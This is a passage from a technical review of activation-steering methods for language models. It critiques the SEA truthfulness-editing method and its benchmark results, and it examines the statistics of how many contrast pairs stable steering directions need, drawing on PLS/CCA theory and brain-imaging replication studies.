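so the edit consists entirely of the disagreement between the two leading subspaces. If they coincide, the projections add up to the original activation. If each subspace is a single line and the lines are 10 degrees apart, the edit stretches the activation by 17% along one direction in their plane and shrinks it by 17% along the perpendicular one.

### An example that SEA leaves unchanged

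Suppose activations have two entries. The first, *c*, depends on the question and equals 3 for half the questions and −3 for the rest. The second encodes only truthfulness. The neutral activation is (*c*, 0), the positive one is (*c*, 1) and the negative one is (*c*, −1).

The difference of means is (0, 2), which lies along the truthfulness axis. Ω⁺ has 9 in its top left corner, because *c*² is always 9, and zeros elsewhere, because *c* × 1 averages zero. Ω⁻ is the same matrix. Both leading subspaces are the first axis for any *K*. The positive projection maps an activation (*x₁*, *x₂*) to (*x₁*, 0), the negative projection maps it to (0, *x₂*), and their sum is (*x₁*, *x₂*). Keeping the extra vector, as the published index range does, would give (2*x₁*, *x₂*), and the rescaling would then halve the first entry again.

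So SEA changes nothing in a dataset where truthfulness separates the two sides perfectly, however many pairs there are.

### What happens without centring

The result doesn't depend on whether the researcher subtracts the averages first. Let *m* be the average neutral activation. Without centring,

Ω⁺ = Cov(*h*, *h⁺*) + *m*(*μ⁺*)*ᵀ*

and similarly for Ω⁻, so the difference between the matrices gains the term *mvᵀ*, where *v* is the difference of means. The shift has come back, but on the right-hand side of the product, which belongs to the completions. SEA uses the left-hand side, where only *m* appears.

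Adding a third entry that is always 4 shows this. The neutral, positive and negative activations become (*c*, 0, 4), (*c*, 1, 4) and (*c*, −1, 4). The leading left vector of both uncentred matrices is now the third axis, with a singular value of 16.5, followed by the first axis, with 9. The leading right vector is (0, 0.24, 0.97) for the positive matrix and (0, −0.24, 0.97) for the negative one. Truthfulness has opposite signs in these right vectors, but the algorithm discards them and keeps the left vectors, which are identical for both matrices, so it again makes no edit.

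More generally, every left vector with a non-zero singular value is a weighted sum of neutral activations. The completions can affect the weights, which lets the average shift influence the vector indirectly when *m* is not zero. But the completions can't introduce a direction outside the span of the neutral activations.

Qiu and colleagues assume that the activations have an average of zero, but they don't subtract an average in their formulas for estimating the matrices and making the edit. The instructions released with their code cover recording the activations, decomposing the matrices and applying the projections, but not centring, and the sample program loads two projection files and no file of averages. A script could still centre the activations before the decomposition, but the left vectors would lack the average shift either way.

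### What the projections can pick up

SEA does change activations when the neutral activation relates differently to the positive and negative completions. Suppose *e* is 1 or −1, independently of *c*, and the neutral, positive and negative activations are (*c*, *e*), (*c*, 1 + *e*) and (*c*, −1). The second entry of the neutral activation now predicts the positive completion but not the negative one. The diagonal entries are 9 and 1 for Ω⁺, and 9 and 0 for Ω⁻.

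The first direction accounts for 81/82, or 98.8%, of the sum of the squared singular values of Ω⁺, so whether SEA makes an edit depends on the threshold *K*. With *K* = 95%, one direction is enough on each side, the subspaces coincide and SEA makes no edit. With *K* = 99.8%, the positive side keeps both directions and the negative side removes only the first, so the sum is (*x₁*, 2*x₂*).

The edit also doesn't consistently move activations toward the truthful side. In the example, the positive completions average *x₂* = 1 and the negative ones average −1, but doubling the second entry moves an activation at 1 to 2 and one at −1 to −2. If most activations lie on one side of zero, the edit moves them in a common direction, but that direction depends on where zero lies and not on *v*. The rescaling would cancel the edit completely in this example, because the edit multiplies a single entry by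 a constant. In a real model the singular vectors mix many entries, so the rescaling cancels only part of the edit.

Truthfulness could produce such a pattern. By the end of the prompt, a model may already encode something about its upcoming answer. If that answer is usually true, the neutral activations would covary more strongly with true completions than with false ones along some directions, and SEA would strengthen those directions. This would be information about truthfulness, though different from what the difference of means measures. Other properties could produce the same pattern. For example, the two matrices would differ in the same way if the prompt predicted the wording of factual answers better than that of invented ones.

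### Results on TruthfulQA

To avoid computing the projections from their test questions, Qiu and colleagues took demonstration pairs from HaluEval, a collection of questions with one factual and one hallucinated answer each. (An appendix names BBQ as the source, but the file names in the released code match HaluEval.) They tested Llama 2 7B Chat on TruthfulQA. Their main measure, MC1, is the percentage of questions on which the model gives the best answer the highest probability. MC2 compares the total probability of the correct answers with that of the incorrect ones.

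With 2,000 pairs, SEA raised MC1 from 36.96 to 39.41 (from 302 to 322 correct answers), a gain reportedly significant at the 5% level in a paired test. A net gain of 20 can be significant at that level only if SEA changed the outcome on at most about 100 questions, leaving it unchanged on at least 700. Qiu and colleagues chose *K* and *L* by two-fold cross-validation on TruthfulQA itself, which makes the gain somewhat optimistic.

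This was the highest MC1 score in the comparison, ahead of 37.01 for inference-time intervention. SEA also raised MC2 from 54.68 to 57.15, but DoLa, which compares the predictions of different layers, scored 60.84. The improvement was smaller when the model wrote its own answers. Truthfulness rose from 47.36 to 50.67, informativeness fell from 69.40 to 68.05, and a combined score rose only from 33.29 to 33.66. A lighter setting, with 1,000 pairs and four edited layers, had a lower MC1 of 38.31 but a higher combined score of 35.25. Light fine-tuning on the same kind of data lowered MC1 but reached a combined score of 42.59, mainly because the model's answers were more informative.

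On the five other models that Qiu and colleagues tested, MC1 rose by 0.1 to 0.8 points, or roughly one to seven questions, and MC2 changed by −0.1 to +0.7 points. When they computed one pair of projections from truthfulness and bias demonstrations together, MC1 on Llama 2 7B Chat was 36.84, one question below the unedited model.

They also varied the number of pairs on Llama 2 7B Chat and found that MC1 first exceeded the unedited score at 25 pairs, then generally rose up to 2,000. With 25 pairs, all the left vectors that carry any covariance are weighted sums of the same 25 neutral activations, so the edit is confined to 25 of the 4,096 dimensions. The small improvement is evidence that the model's answers respond to changes in those dimensions. It is weak evidence that the directions are stable, because activations from another 25 questions would span a different space and might give different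 directions.

### Ablations

Qiu and colleagues then removed or changed one part of the method at a time:

| Setting | MC1 | Correct, of 817 | MC2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 36.96 | 302 | 54.68 |
| SEA | 39.41 | 322 | 57.15 |
| Roles of the two sides reversed | 35.13 | 287 | 53.38 |
| Positive projection only | 26.56 | 217 | 53.32 |
| Negative projection only | 34.88 | 285 | 52.61 |
| Plain average of the two projections | 35.86 | 293 | 54.01 |
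| Top three layers only | 38.43 | 314 | 55.77 |
| Bottom three layers only | 36.23 | 296 | 54.56 |
| Average over all tokens | 36.96 | 302 | 54.55 |
| One random token | 36.96 | 302 | 53.6 |

Both single projections score below the unedited model, although one keeps 99.8% of the squared singular values and the other 0.2%. Qiu and colleagues suggest that each supplies information the other loses. The derivation gives a more specific reason. If *A* and *B* are nearly equal, *A* and *I* − *B* split the activation into two parts that nearly sum to the original, so keeping either part alone damages the activation. The positive projection does more damage because it keeps only a few directions.

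Near-equality also matters for the plain average. If the two projections add up to *z*, their average is *z*/2, so averaging roughly halves the output of the edited layers. Qiu and colleagues suggest that averaging disrupts the correlations between activations, but the smaller output could explain the lower score equally well.

The last two rows fit the derivation closely. In the TruthfulQA example that Qiu and colleagues print, the positive and negative demonstrations share a long instruction and six worked questions and differ only in the final answer. The shared tokens come first, so they have identical activations on both sides. Averaging over all tokens therefore makes *h⁺* and *h⁻* nearly equal, which makes *A* and *B* nearly equal and the edit very small. MC1 returned to 302 correct answers, and MC2 moved by 0.13 points. A random token usually falls in the shared part too. Using one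 also gave 302 correct answers, but MC2 fell by about one point, so that edit had some effect.

Performance followed a similar pattern as the threshold *K* increased, rising until about 99.5% and then declining in tests with one to five edited layers. Qiu and colleagues attribute the decline to noise in the positive demonstrations and to the loss of useful information on the negative side. But some decline would occur even without noise, because at *K* = 100%, with fewer pairs than entries and no centring, both leading subspaces normally become the whole space spanned by the neutral activations. Then *A* = *B*, and the score must return to that of the unedited model.

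Qiu and colleagues compute a different covariance, between the activations and their positive or negative labels, to explain why the top layers work better. The sum of its singular values, which they call a signature, tends to rise towards the top layers in most of the models. After centring, this signature would be proportional to the length of the difference of means, so it includes the average shift that the edit lacks. They refer to the same uncentred formula, in which the overall average also contributes, so part of the rise may reflect larger activations in later layers.

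### Reversing the projections

Qiu and colleagues rely most on the reversed setting, in which they kept the directions of greatest covariance with the untruthful completions and removed those of greatest covariance with the truthful ones. MC1 fell from 39.41 to 35.13, below the unedited model's 36.96. They write that this "proves" that the projections capture information about the model's behaviour from the demonstrations.

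Before the rescaling, the reversed setting gives *Bz* + (*I* − *A*)*z* = *z* − (*A* − *B*)*z*, which is the same edit with the opposite sign. The results are roughly symmetrical, with 20 more correct answers under the original edit and 15 fewer under the reversed one. This rules out the possibility that any edit of this size raises the score. The gap of 35 questions is also hard to attribute to chance, although the loss of 15 on its own might be due to chance. That loss would be significant at the 5% level only if the reversed edit changed whether the answer was correct on at most about 58 questions, and Qiu and colleagues report no test for it.

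The opposite signs don't show that the edit concerns truthfulness. Almost any small edit changes a score slightly, and reversing it usually has the opposite effect. A researcher who chooses *K* and *L* by TruthfulQA score will tend to choose settings where the forward edit helps, so the reversed edit will tend to hurt. An artefact such as answer length would also produce opposite signs. If factual and hallucinated answers differ in length in a way that depends on the question, *A* and *B* differ because of length, and reversing the projections reverses the effect of length.

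A better control would be to swap the positive and negative completions in a random half of the pairs, then recompute the projections and retune *K* and *L*. This would keep the same questions and completions but remove any consistent difference between the two sides. If the gain also disappeared, that would mean it depends on such a difference. The test still couldn't show whether that difference is truthfulness or length, because the swap removes both.

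### SEA in a later comparison

In October 2026, Xenos and colleagues included a version of SEA among their baselines. Its scores were close to the unsteered model's on almost every measure. Scores for emotions, personality traits and TruthfulQA range from 0 to 100. AxBench, which tests whether the model can work concepts such as fishing or dog training into its answers, is scored from 0 to 2.

| Test | Model | Unsteered | SEA | Difference of means |
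|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions | Llama-3.1-8B | 16.5 | 17.7 | 58.6 |
| Emotions | Qwen3-8B | 19.7 | 20.9 | 61.9 |
| Emotions | Gemma-2-9B | 23.2 | 24.8 | 78.9 |
| Personality | Llama-3.1-8B | 66.9 | 67.8 | 75.2 |
| Personality | Qwen3-8B | 67.7 | 68.3 | 77.2 |
| Personality | Gemma-2-9B | 60.7 | 61.7 | 77.2 |
| AxBench | Qwen3-8B | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| AxBench | Gemma-2-9B | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
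| TruthfulQA | Gemma-2-9B | 79.5 | 79.7 | 84.8 |

Averaged over the three models, SEA's relative gain on AxBench was 35%, against 143% for the difference of means. The unsteered scores are close to zero, so the 35% is a small absolute gain. Xenos and colleagues also report each method at its best-scoring strength, so chance variation between strengths probably accounts for some of SEA's gain. On Gemma, SEA's best strength was the lowest available for 23 of the 50 AxBench concepts, as would be expected if strength made little difference and ties went to the first value tried.

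The sample outputs are more direct evidence, since SEA's printed excerpts for one AxBench prompt and one personality prompt match the unsteered ones word for word. In 20-turn conversations on Qwen3-8B, 2% of SEA's replies expressed the intended concept at the start and none did at the end, compared with about 2% throughout for the unsteered model. SEA's replies remained fluent. Steering with the difference of means put the concept into about half of the replies, but the share of fluent replies fell from 65% to 13%.

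The derivation predicts these results if the concepts mainly shift the average activation, but the comparison does not replicate the original SEA setup. Xenos and colleagues edited one fixed layer near the middle of each model, whereas the best SEA setting edited the last 21 layers. They also blended the projected activation with the original using an adjustable weight, and they averaged activations over all the tokens of a text, which removed the MC1 gain in the original ablation. Any of these changes could have weakened SEA.

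## How many pairs a stable direction needs

A direction is stable if independent samples of pairs give similar directions. The number of pairs this takes depends on the method. A difference of means can be stable with a few dozen to a few hundred pairs, because it estimates only an average. LDA and CCA also estimate a covariance matrix, which can take tens of thousands of pairs when activations have 4,096 entries. PLS between two sets of activations, the calculation behind SEA, may not detect the shared signal unless its strength passes a threshold. A stable direction can still contain artefacts.

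### The error in a difference of means

Let *v* be the difference of means over an unlimited number of pairs, including any artefacts. With *n* pairs, the difference of means is *v* + *ē*, where *ē* is the average of the pair-specific parts *eᵢ*. If *T* is the total variance of the pair differences (the sum of the variances of their entries), the squared length of *ē* is *T*/*n* on average.

If the noise is spread over many dimensions, *ē* is almost perpendicular to *v*, because a random vector in a high-dimensional space has only a small component along any given line. By Pythagoras, the squared length of the estimate is about ‖*v*‖² + *T*/*n*, and the squared cosine of its angle with *v* is

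cos² ≈ ‖*v*‖² / (‖*v*‖² + *T*/*n*) = *ns* / (1 + *ns*), where *s* = ‖*v*‖² / *T*

The ratio *s* measures the average shift relative to the variation around it. With *s* = 0.1, 25 pairs give a squared cosine of 2.5/3.5 = 0.71, or an angle of 32 degrees, and 250 pairs give 25/26 = 0.96, or 11 degrees. With *s* = 0.01, reaching the same angles takes ten times as many pairs. The number of activation entries affects the result only through *T*, so a wider model needs more pairs only if the extra entries add proportionally more noise than shift.

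Two estimates from separate sets of pairs also have errors that are nearly perpendicular to each other, so the cosine between the estimates is *ns*/(1 + *ns*), without a square root. If two such estimates have a cosine of 0.71 with each other, each has a cosine of about 0.85 with *v*, so their agreement understates how close each one is to *v*.

The noise also makes the estimate too long. With *s* = 0.1, a vector from five pairs is about 1.7 times as long as *v*, and one from 250 pairs is only 2% too long. A researcher can estimate *s*, corrected for this extra length, by dividing the vector's squared length by the total variance and subtracting 1/*n*. With 25 pairs, a ratio of 0.14 implies *s* = 0.10, while pure noise would produce a ratio of 0.04.

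The extra length may explain a result in *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), which varied the number of examples behind each steering vector. As examples were added, the raw difference between the two sides shrank, yet steering improved. Vectors from small datasets worked best at low strengths, and vectors from larger ones could be used at higher strengths before the text degraded. The formula predicts this pattern because the part of the vector along *v* has about the same length for any number of pairs, so a vector from a small dataset adds about the same useful shift but more noise.

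The approximation is less reliable when a few directions carry most of the noise. If all the noise lies along one axis perpendicular to *v*, with *s* = 0.1 and 25 pairs, the average squared error is the same as before. But the error varies far more from sample to sample, and one sample in twenty gives an angle above 51 degrees.

### Convergence in language models

*From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov et al., 2026) measured convergence for 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts, such as truthfulness and lying. Language models wrote 1,000 stories for each side of each pair, and each story shared its premise with one on the opposite side. The researchers averaged the activations over each story, computed directions as differences of means, and compared directions from separate sets of stories. The ranges below cover the medians for three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. The last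 column gives the formula's prediction for the larger sample in each half of the table, using *s* from the smaller sample.

| Stories per side | Sampling | Measured cosine | Predicted cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | each side separately | 0.39–0.47 | used to find *s* |
| 128 | each side separately | 0.91–0.93 | 0.91–0.93 |
| 250 | matched stories together | 0.988–0.990 | used to find *s* |
| 500 | matched stories together | 0.994–0.995 | 0.994–0.995 |

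The predictions match the measurements. The implied value of *s* is 0.08 to 0.11 when the two sides are sampled separately and 0.33 to 0.40 when matched stories stay together, so matching seems to remove roughly three quarters of the noise variance. With matching, 25 pairs would give a cosine of about 0.95 with *v*.

Braun found slower convergence with 36 sets of short questions on Llama 2 7B Chat. For most sets, the direction from 100 pairs had a cosine above 0.9 with the direction from 500 pairs, and the direction from 150 pairs had a cosine above 0.95. The 100 and 150 pairs were drawn from the same 500, which inflates these cosines. Even if the questions had no average effect on the activations, the direction from 150 pairs would have a cosine of about 0.55 with the direction from all 500. After correcting for the overlap, the measured 0.9 at 100 pairs corresponds to a cosine of 0.87 with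 *v*, and the 0.95 at 150 pairs to 0.93. Both imply that *s* is 0.03 to 0.04.

*s* is probably lower partly because Braun read each activation at a single answer token, whereas Scherbakov and colleagues averaged over a whole story. When the answer is a letter, each pair also includes the difference between "A" and "B", whose sign varies from pair to pair, and this adds to the total variance.

Braun also found that directions converged faster for behaviours that were easier to steer. Steering also worked better where the individual pair differences pointed in similar directions. The formula connects convergence with this agreement, because a single difference has a typical cosine of √(*s*/(1 + *s*)) with *v*. Convergence speed and agreement therefore both measure *s*, and neither is separate evidence that a direction captures the intended property.

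In all three models, the direction for "truthfulness vs lying" was among the slowest 5% to converge of the concept pairs that Scherbakov and colleagues tested. They could predict much of the variation in speed from the words in the stories alone. The more similar the word frequencies on the two sides, the more slowly the direction converged, with rank correlations of 0.59 to 0.65. This similarity also distinguished the 52 slowest pairs from the 52 fastest almost perfectly. Story length was only weakly associated with speed.

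This relationship makes fast convergence harder to use as a quality check. Different vocabulary may be part of the concept, as it probably is for formality and casualness, or it may be an artefact that gives each pair the same large shift. A truthful and an untruthful story can use nearly the same words, so a well-matched truthfulness set may need more pairs than a badly matched one.

A direction can separate the two sides accurately before it becomes stable. With eight stories per side, agreement between directions was only 0.39 to 0.47, but a randomly chosen unseen story from the positive side scored above one from the negative side 81% to 93% of the time. An inaccurate direction can still classify because a cosine of 0.65 with *v* preserves 65% of the distance between the two sides' averages. If the noise is similar in all directions, the spread of the scores stays about the same.

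### Why random labels can look perfect

Accuracy on the pairs that produced the direction is much weaker evidence. Twenty-five pairs give 50 activations of 4,096 entries each. After centring, a direction *w* reproduces the labels exactly if *w · hᵢ* = *yᵢ* for every activation, which gives 50 equations in 4,096 unknowns. Centring makes one equation redundant, and the other 49 have a solution unless the activations have some further linear dependence. This holds for any assignment of 25 positive and 25 negative labels, whatever the labels mean, and the resulting scores have a sample correlation of 1 with the labels.

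There are also infinitely many solutions. Any vector perpendicular to all 50 centred activations can be added to *w* without changing their scores, and these vectors form a 4,047-dimensional space. The sample covariance matrix has no inverse for the same reason, so the LDA formula *S*⁻¹*v* has no unique value. Software often uses a pseudo-inverse instead, which leaves out the directions in which the sample doesn't vary.

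Statisticians call this setting *high-dimension, low-sample-size*, and Hall, Marron and Neeman described its geometry in 2005. If the 4,096 entries are independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, every activation has a length close to 64, and any two are almost perpendicular and about 91 apart. The activations therefore lie near the corners of a regular simplex, the many-dimensional counterpart of an equilateral triangle, and a hyperplane can separate any group of them from the rest.

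The difference of means separates randomly labeled examples too. If we randomly label 25 examples of this noise positive and 25 negative, the difference of means has a length of about 18. Along its direction, the positive examples score near +9 and the negative ones near −9, with a standard deviation of about 1. A plot of these scores would show two distant clusters, but new activations would score around zero whatever their label.

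More data removes the effect slowly. A result that Thomas Cover published in 1965 implies that, in this many dimensions, random labels are almost always separable until there are nearly twice as many activations as dimensions. The chance of separation falls to one half at about twice the number of dimensions, or about 8,200 activations. Even with 10,000 activations, a least-squares fit to random labels reaches an average squared correlation of *d*/(*N* − 1) = 0.41, or a correlation of about 0.64, where *d* is the number of dimensions and *N* is the number of activations.

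Even with enough data to invert the covariance, LDA can estimate the direction poorly. Suppose a researcher knows *v* exactly and estimates only the covariance, and the true covariance is the same in all directions. The squared cosine between the estimated and true LDA directions is then about 1 − *d*/*N*, by a standard result on random matrices. With 8,192 activations, the cosine is only 0.71. Reaching 0.95 takes about 42,000 activations, or 21,000 pairs. Regularisation lowers this requirement by limiting how far the estimated covariance can rotate the direction.

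### A detection threshold for partial least squares

SEA uses PLS between two sets of activations, so it has to find a pattern of variation that both sets share. Mergny and Zdeborová (2025), in *Spectral Thresholds in Correlated Spiked Models*, worked out when this is possible. In their simplest model, each set is noise plus one signal, which moves each sample's activation along a fixed direction in proportion to a hidden score. The hidden scores in the two sets have correlation *ρ*. The noise has the same variance in all directions, and the numbers of samples and variables grow in a fixed ratio.

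The singular values of a cross-covariance matrix made of pure noise form a continuous band with a sharp upper edge. If the signal is weak, the largest singular value stays at that edge, and the cosine between the leading singular vectors and the true directions is zero in the limit. Once the signal passes a threshold, a singular value separates from the band and the cosine begins to rise, a change called a *phase transition*. The difference of means has no such threshold, because it averages activations according to their known labels.

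The threshold follows from the roots of two polynomials. If both sets have *d* variables and equally strong signals, the polynomials in the current version of the paper, which restores a term missing from the first, can be solved directly. With *α* = *n*/*d* and *τ* = (*α* + √(*α*² + 8*α*))/2, PLS detects the signal when

signal variance / noise variance per dimension > (*τ*/*α*) / (1 + *ρ*√(1 + *τ*))

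For perfectly correlated signals and *n* well below *d*, the right-hand side is close to √(*d*/2*n*), so halving the threshold takes about four times as many pairs. The table gives exact values for 4,096 entries. It also shows the threshold for principal component analysis (PCA) applied to each set separately, which is √(*d*/*n*).

| Pairs | PLS, *ρ* = 1 | PLS, *ρ* = 0.3 | Separate PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
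| 25 | 9.1 | 14.1 | 12.8 |
| 100 | 4.5 | 7.2 | 6.4 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 2,000 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.4 |

A signal can reach a ratio of 9 while accounting for only about 0.2% of the total variance, because the ratio compares the signal with the noise along just one of 4,096 dimensions.

Mergny and Zdeborová describe a wide range of signal strengths at low correlation where running PCA on each set separately finds both signals, while PLS, which uses the two sets together, finds neither. For equally strong signals, their formula gives a crossover between the two methods at a correlation of about 0.43 with 25 pairs and 0.50 with 1,000. PLS is most useful when one set has a strong signal and the other a weak one, because the strong signal helps PLS find the weak one if the two are correlated enough.

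They also proved that PLS detects every signal that CCA detects in this model. Their comparison requires more samples than there are variables in the two sets combined, which means more than 8,192 pairs for two sets of 4,096 entries. The model's noise has equal variance in all directions, so CCA's rescaling can only add error. In real activations the variance is uneven, and the rescaling can help once there is enough data to estimate that variance.

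Uneven variance also limits what we can conclude about SEA from the table. Topic probably has a large effect on activations at the end of both the prompt and the answer, so 25 pairs may be enough to detect it. But the SEA edit depends on differences between the positive and negative subspaces, whose leading directions are probably similar. With a cutoff at 99.8% of the squared singular values, many of the differences may lie in weak directions near the cutoff, where noise matters most.

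### Distorted components above the threshold

A component that is distinguishable from noise may still misrepresent what the two sets share. *High-Dimensional Partial Least Squares* (Léger and Chatelain, 2025) studies a broader model with several shared signals and others that occur in only one set. It derives the same threshold equation and identifies three kinds of distortion.

*Spurious individual components* come from a strong signal in only one of the sets. The signal's scores covary by chance with noise in the other set, and the stronger the signal, the larger this covariance. In one simulation with 8,000 samples, 800 variables in one set and 4,000 in the other, the sets had no signal in common, yet four components were distinguishable from the noise. For the strongest signal in the smaller set, the theoretical squared cosine between the PLS direction and the signal's own direction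 was about 0.84. The paired PLS direction in the larger set was meaningless.

With two sets of 4,096 entries and 25 pairs, a signal in one set produces such a component when its variance is more than 18.6 times the noise variance per dimension. With 1,000 pairs, the threshold falls to 3.4 times. The component therefore remains as pairs are added, but it moves down the ranking because accidental covariance shrinks with more samples while real covariance doesn't.

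*Duplicated components* arise when the hidden scores in the two sets are only partly correlated. A single shared signal can then produce two pairs of singular vectors. In another of Léger and Chatelain's simulations, two shared signals produced three components. Mergny and Zdeborová found a case in which the first two components both came from one signal, and a second signal appeared only in the third and fourth. A researcher who kept two components would miss the second signal. The number of components above the noise is therefore an unreliable count of the properties that the sets share.

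*Skewed directions* occur even with perfectly correlated signals. With several signals, the PLS directions generally converge on mixtures of the directions that noise-free data would give, and the skew disappears only as the signals become infinitely strong. If truthfulness and answer length were both shared signals, noise could add to the mixing in the earlier example with four completions.

Léger and Chatelain also proved that whenever separate PCA detects all the shared signals, PLS detects them too and separates them further from the noise. This agrees with the table for perfectly correlated signals, where PLS with 25 pairs needs a ratio of 9.1 and PCA needs 12.8. At a correlation of 0.3, however, PLS needs a higher ratio than PCA, according to the threshold equation that appears in both papers.

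None of these distortions carries over directly to the difference of means, which is PLS with a single label. Léger and Chatelain exclude that case because their theory requires the number of variables in both sets to grow with the sample size.

### Sample sizes in brain imaging

Neuroscientists have tested CCA and PLS on real data by relating brain scans to behaviour. Helmer, Warrington and colleagues (2024), in *On the stability of canonical correlation analysis and partial least squares*, generated artificial datasets with one known association between two sets of variables. Within each set, a few directions had much more variance than the rest, as in real scans. The researchers varied the number of variables, the true correlation and the sample size, then compared the estimates with the known association.

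The required sample size was the smallest that gave at least a 90% chance of detecting the association and at most 10% error in its strength, weights, scores and loadings. With a true correlation of 0.3, CCA needed about 50 samples per feature, counting the features in both sets, so two sets of eight features would need about 800 people. Typical studies had about five samples per feature. PLS generally needed even more samples than CCA, and its requirement grew faster than the number of features, so a fixed number of samples per feature was only an approximate guide.

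CCA's weights were visibly unstable in small samples, with an average similarity near zero between independent datasets. PLS weights could be similar across small datasets and still be wrong, because they were biased towards the first principal component of each set of variables, whether or not that component was related to the other set.

For example, suppose one axis has a standard deviation of 10 and is unrelated to the other set, while a second axis has a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.3 with a variable in that set. If the variable's standard deviation is also 1, the true covariances are 0 and 0.3. With 25 samples, the first axis's sample covariance with the variable has a standard deviation of 10/√25 = 2, so chance alone usually makes it larger in magnitude than the second axis's. Reducing that standard deviation to 0.3 takes about 1,100 samples. Different small samples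 lead to the same kind of error because the same axis has the high variance each time.

The same bias would look different in a difference of means. PLS directions between two sets have no fixed sign, since reversing both directions of a pair leaves their covariance unchanged, so stability measures usually ignore the sign. In a difference of means, the labels fix the sign. If noise along one axis dominated, the directions from independent samples would point each way along that axis about half the time. Comparing them with signed cosines would reveal the problem, but with absolute cosines the noise may be mistaken for stability.

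Helmer and colleagues saw similar behaviour in real scans. In data from about 950 people in the Human Connectome Project, CCA weights from separate subsamples had little in common, and PLS weights agreed moderately. Both were highly stable in data from 20,000 people in the UK Biobank, a British health database. They also found that, across 100 published CCA results from 31 papers, the number of samples per feature alone explained 83% of the variation in the reported correlations, which suggests that many of those correlations reflected overfitting more than biology.

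Stability depends on the strength of the association as well as the number of samples. *Stability test of canonical correlation analysis for studying brain‐behavior relationships* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) compared subgroups of 468 people from a sample of 936. CCA was unstable when there were too few people per variable or the relationship was too weak.

Even a highly significant component can be unstable. In *Comparing the stability and reproducibility of brain-behavior relationships*, Nakua, Yu and colleagues (2024) related the thickness of 68 brain regions to 11 scores for behavioural problems in 9,191 children, more than 100 children per variable. The first component was significant at *p* < 0.001 with both PLS and CCA, but its CCA correlation was only 0.13 and it wasn't consistently stable or reproducible. When they replaced the behavioural scores with seven cognitive tests,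 the correlation was 0.21 and the component was stable.

A larger UK Biobank study gives a lower figure. *Replicability of multivariate brain-behaviour associations depends on clinical profile* (Wang, McPherson and colleagues, 2026) related 162 brain measures to 43 measures of cognitive performance in 40,514 people. With 50 people, the average CCA correlation was 1.00 in the data used for fitting and −0.03 in new data. The results became replicable at around 500 people, or about 2.4 per original measure.

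This is much lower than 50 per feature, mainly because the standard was less strict. Wang and colleagues tested whether the correlation in new data was above chance and whether the strongest loadings kept their order, while Helmer and colleagues required small errors in every part of the result. With 487 healthy people, Wang and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.15 in new data, compared with 0.27 in the largest healthy sample. The correlation reached 0.24 with 487 people who had a history of psychoactive substance use, whereas the healthy group needed 1,116. When the association is stronger, a sample less than half the size can therefore be enough.

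### What carries over to steering

At 50 samples per feature, CCA between two sets of 4,096 activation entries would need about 410,000 pairs. That figure would be misleading for most steering directions, partly because they come from a difference of means, which doesn't require estimating a covariance matrix.

Contrasts in activations are also far stronger than those in the brain studies. With 128 stories per side, the directions that Scherbakov and colleagues computed ranked unseen positive stories above negative ones 98.5% to 99.7% of the time. If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, this corresponds to a correlation of 0.84 to 0.89 between score and label. The brain studies found correlations of roughly 0.1 to 0.5. Experimenters create the contrast in a steering dataset, while the brain studies rely on existing variation among people.

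Pairs are also cheap to generate. Scherbakov and colleagues spent about 48 cents on the 2,000 stories for each pair of concepts. They found that a pilot with eight stories per side gave a good indication of which concepts would converge slowly. Since a language model can write hundreds more pairs, there is little reason to settle for 25.

However, generated pairs are less independent than people in a health database. They may share a template, a writing style or a small set of situations. Suppose this common origin gives the errors of any two pairs a correlation of 0.05. The variance of their average then levels off at 5% of *T*, so 1,000 pairs give an average only about as precise as 20 independent pairs would. Comparing random halves of the dataset would not reveal the problem, because both halves have the same origin.

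This effect can be large, as in Scherbakov and colleagues' data, where two language models each wrote half of the stories. Directions from random halves of the collection, with 500 stories per side, had a cosine of 0.994 to 0.995, an angle of about 6 degrees. When each half came from a different model, the cosine was only 0.865 to 0.873, or about 30 degrees. Almost all of that gap would remain however many stories the two models wrote.

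## Regularisation and the removal of shared variation

Collecting more pairs reduces sampling error but not systematic error, and the same is true of most statistical remedies for small samples. Ridge penalties, shrinkage, sparsity and truncation make an estimate less sensitive to chance by favouring some directions over others. An artefact that lies along a favoured direction becomes harder to remove. Reducing systematic error requires extra information, such as examples of other concepts that contain the same artefact.

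| Remedy | Sampling error | Systematic error |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge and shrinkage | Lower for LDA and CCA | Higher or lower, depending on the artefact's variance |
| Principal components before CCA | Lower | Lower only if the artefact has little variance |
| Sparse PLS and CCA | Lower if the property occupies few entries | No general effect |
| Truncation of singular values | Lower if the signal is strong | Strong artefacts remain |
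| Mean-centring | About the same | Lower for anything common to all classes |
| Contrastive projection (a 2026 method) | Partly lower | Lower for variation that other classes share |

### Ridge penalties and shrinkage

LDA and CCA multiply the difference of means by an inverse covariance matrix, which is distorted when the sample is small. In the earlier example with 8,192 activations and equal true variances, the sample variances along the principal axes range from about 0.09 to 2.9 times the true value. The inverse therefore scales some components of the direction 34 times as much as others by chance.

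Shrinkage mixes the sample covariance *Ĉ* with a multiple of the identity matrix:

(1 − *λ*)*Ĉ* + *λ*(tr *Ĉ*/*d*)*I*

Here tr *Ĉ*/*d* is the average variance per entry, and *λ* runs from 0 to 1. This is the ridge scheme described earlier, with the constant matched to the scale of the data. A researcher can set *λ* by hand or use an analytical rule. *Mahalanobis PatchCore* (2026), a paper on detecting industrial defects, describes the best-known rule, Ledoit–Wolf, which chooses the *λ* that minimises the expected squared error in the covariance matrix. That *λ* may not give the best steering direction.

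Shrinkage of this kind changes the variances but keeps the sample's principal axes, which may also be wrong. If there are 1,000 activations with 4,096 entries each, and a signal has four times the variance of the noise in any one direction, standard results on random matrices imply that the sample variance along the signal's estimated axis is about twice the true value and that the axis is about 53 degrees off. *Whitening Spherical Gaussian Mixtures in the Large-Dimensional Regime* (2025) derives factors that correct dot products for both distortions, but it leaves the estimated axes unchanged.

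A penalty on a trained probe has a less obvious side effect. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, rewrite the usual penalty, *τ*‖*w*‖², in coordinates where every principal axis has variance 1. It becomes

*τ* Σ *qⱼ*²/*λⱼ*

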